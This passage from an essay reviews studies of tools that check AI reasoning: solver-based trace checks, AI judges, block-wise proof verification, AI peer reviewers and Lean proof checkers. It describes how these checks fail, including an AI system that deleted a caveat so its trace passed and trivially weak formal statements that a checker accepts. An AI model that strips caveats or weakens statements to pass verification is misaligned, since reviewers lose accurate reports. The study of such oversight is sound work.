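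The other labels can mislead too. In a puzzle about animals, one trace included the claim that the mouse eats the tiger and that there are no other eating relationships. This is false because, in the puzzle, the rabbit eats the dog. The tool labeled the claim ungrounded rather than contradictory, apparently because it hadn't yet turned the sentence about the rabbit into a premise. In a tax problem, the tool couldn't translate the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", because its formal language can't express "might". The AI system deleted the remark and the trace passed. The remark wasn't necessary to the argument, but the same process could remove a caveat that a reviewer should see.

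Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer. Their figures support this for logic puzzles, but much less for medicine and tax law. The last column below follows from the published figures:

| Material | Traces that passed | Right answers among these | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
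| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

A right answer can come from inconsistent reasoning, so answer correctness doesn't directly measure how well the tool judges consistency. Most traces failed, usually because a step was ungrounded, and a reviewer would still have to read those. These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models may translate more reliably.

### AI models as reviewers

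A simpler method is to ask another AI model whether the reasoning is sound. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested this on 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. An AI model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but didn't follow. Three AI judges from 2025 then checked the solutions for the error.

When the judges saw only the rewritten step and what came before it, they rejected it 83–95% of the time, and wrongly rejected 10–30% of the original steps. When they saw the whole solution, they reported an error in 88–94% of the flawed solutions but also in 40–55% of the sound ones. They named the right step in only 56–68% of cases.

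The judges' misses resemble those of human readers. The steps that one judge, o4-mini, wrongly accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than the steps it caught, and o4-mini tended to say that the accepted steps "directly follow". When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of a solution, the judges still rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4. The reference score was 2.2, but it came from GPT-4.1, one of the same three judges, which was given the complete solution and the deleted steps. If a model and a person both tend to overlook missing steps and errors in smooth prose, the second check adds less protection than one would expect from the detection rates.

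*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a way to reduce how much an AI checker has to consider at once. An AI model rewrites a proof as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each block separately. In one proof, an early result established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. The lemma's block included a copy of the early result, so the checker could compare the two directly, and it caught the mistake.

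On the 24 errors that First Proof referees reported, one run of this method found 66%, compared with 54% for an AI model that read the whole proof, a difference of only about three errors. On 100 research papers whose authors later admitted a mistake, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight attempts. The rewriting can also change the argument, so someone has to compare the blocks with the original. Human reviewers might benefit from such blocks too, but the experiments tested only AI checkers.

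A more specific question can also help an AI judge. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, an AI judge checked 1,395 proofs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The first check, for missing cases and invalid steps, reported 18 errors. A second check covered the proofs that had passed the first but took a different route from the classical proof. It tested whether all of a proof's claims about points, lines and angles could be true of a single figure, and found 11 more errors, in proofs whose individual steps looked sound.

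Two experts overturned only three of these 29 reports. In all three, the first check had objected to a missing case that the proposition didn't require. The experts upheld all 11 reports of conflicts about the figures. However, they saw the judge's explanation of each error, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The study provides much less evidence about what the judge missed. The experts read only 18 of the accepted proofs that didn't follow the classical route, and found no errors. If 15% of such proofs had been flawed, a sample of 18 would still have contained no flawed proofs about one time in 20. The experts didn't sample the larger group of proofs that followed the classical route.

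### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied AI reviews of human work. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
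|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but more of their criticisms were worth having. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically reliable. Part of that lead could come from the instructions, which limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. The human reviewers averaged nearly nine and included more minor points.

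The scientists praised the AI reviewers for catching inconsistencies between a paper's abstract, methods and results, and for comparing papers with their computer code. In one physics paper, GPT-5.2 flagged a formula in the text that didn't clearly match the published algorithm. The scientist who assessed this criticism was impressed, and said they didn't regularly read the code themselves because it takes too long.

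But the AI reviewers also failed at similar comparisons. In 37 comments, scientists complained that an AI reviewer had reported something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that a paper on air pollution hadn't corrected for a known bias, but the paper had an equation and several lines of text about that correction. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the models' limited memory. When the material gets too long, the system summarises what it has read and loses details. So an AI reviewer can make some of the distant comparisons that people skip, but a person still has to check each complaint against the paper.

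More AI reviewers wouldn't necessarily help, because they repeat each other more than people do. Two criticisms of the same paper made the same point 21% of the time when they came from different AI models, compared with about 3% when they came from different human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the specific criticisms that a human reviewer made, so an editor who replaced three people with three models would lose about half of the people's criticisms.

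### Proof checkers and the meaning of the statement

Proof checkers take over the most work. In Lean, the most widely used one in the studies of AI proofs, somebody writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program verifies that every step follows by fixed rules, regardless of the proof's length or style. An accepted proof establishes the formal theorem, so the reviewer no longer has to follow the argument but still has to judge whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant.

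Suppose an AI system has to prove that every backup finishes within an hour. If the formal definition of "backup" includes only backups that finish within an hour, the proof is trivial and the checker will accept it. Every step is valid, but an engineer can't use the result to conclude that last night's backup finished within an hour.

Such mistakes are common even when experts write the statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 papers into Lean by hand. A team that included mathematicians experienced with Lean reviewed every statement for problems such as missing hypotheses and wrong edge cases. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. Another collection, with 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections of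 this kind by October 2026.

For seven other papers, the audit found that the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as written. One theorem limits a quantity to at most a multiple of the logarithm of a whole number. If that number is 1, its logarithm is 0, so the limit is also 0, but the quantity is always positive. Mathematicians would naturally assume that the number is at least 2. Experts can supply a missing premise so easily that they don't notice it is missing, much as the AI models filled in the parts that researchers had removed from definitions.

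A false formal statement is easier to catch than one that is true but weaker than intended. Attempts to prove a false statement will fail, and someone may find a counterexample. A statement that is too weak may be easier to prove than the intended theorem, and the checker gives no warning. Browning and colleagues therefore encouraged the AI auditors to test special cases and to look for a suspiciously simple proof or disproof.

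A proof checker also doesn't test whether a theorem's assumptions are consistent with one another. Any conclusion follows validly from assumptions that can't all be true, so a contradiction among them makes the theorem easier to prove. To rule this out, somebody has to find a case that satisfies all the assumptions. The mental-model theory describes the same search for a single possible situation, but here the person needs to examine only the theorem's statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

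### Less to remember, and something else to judge

Only the interactive displays have direct evidence that they help people find errors. They probably help by reducing how much a reader has to remember. The other studies measured the tools themselves or asked experts to assess the output, so they don't show whether a reviewer with VeriCoT or an AI judge catches more contradictions than one working alone. The reviewer might even do worse, because the doctors who thought a citation supported a wrong answer often gave up their own correct answer, and a trace marked "verified" could have the same effect.

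With the solver and the proof checker, people mostly have to judge the translation, the added premises or the formal statement instead of checking consistency directly. This helps when those are short and the reviewer can read them. A doctor who has never studied logic would struggle to see that a formula about channels can be true even if there are no macromolecules, and a plain-English version of the formula might hide the problem again.

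These tools could do more to make people consider alternatives. When a solver finds that a set of formulas is consistent, it can often produce an example situation where they are all true. VeriCoT already passes such details to the AI model that revises the trace. If it also described the situation to the reviewer, a biologist checking the revised connexin argument could see that the example contained no macromolecules and would know that something had gone wrong.
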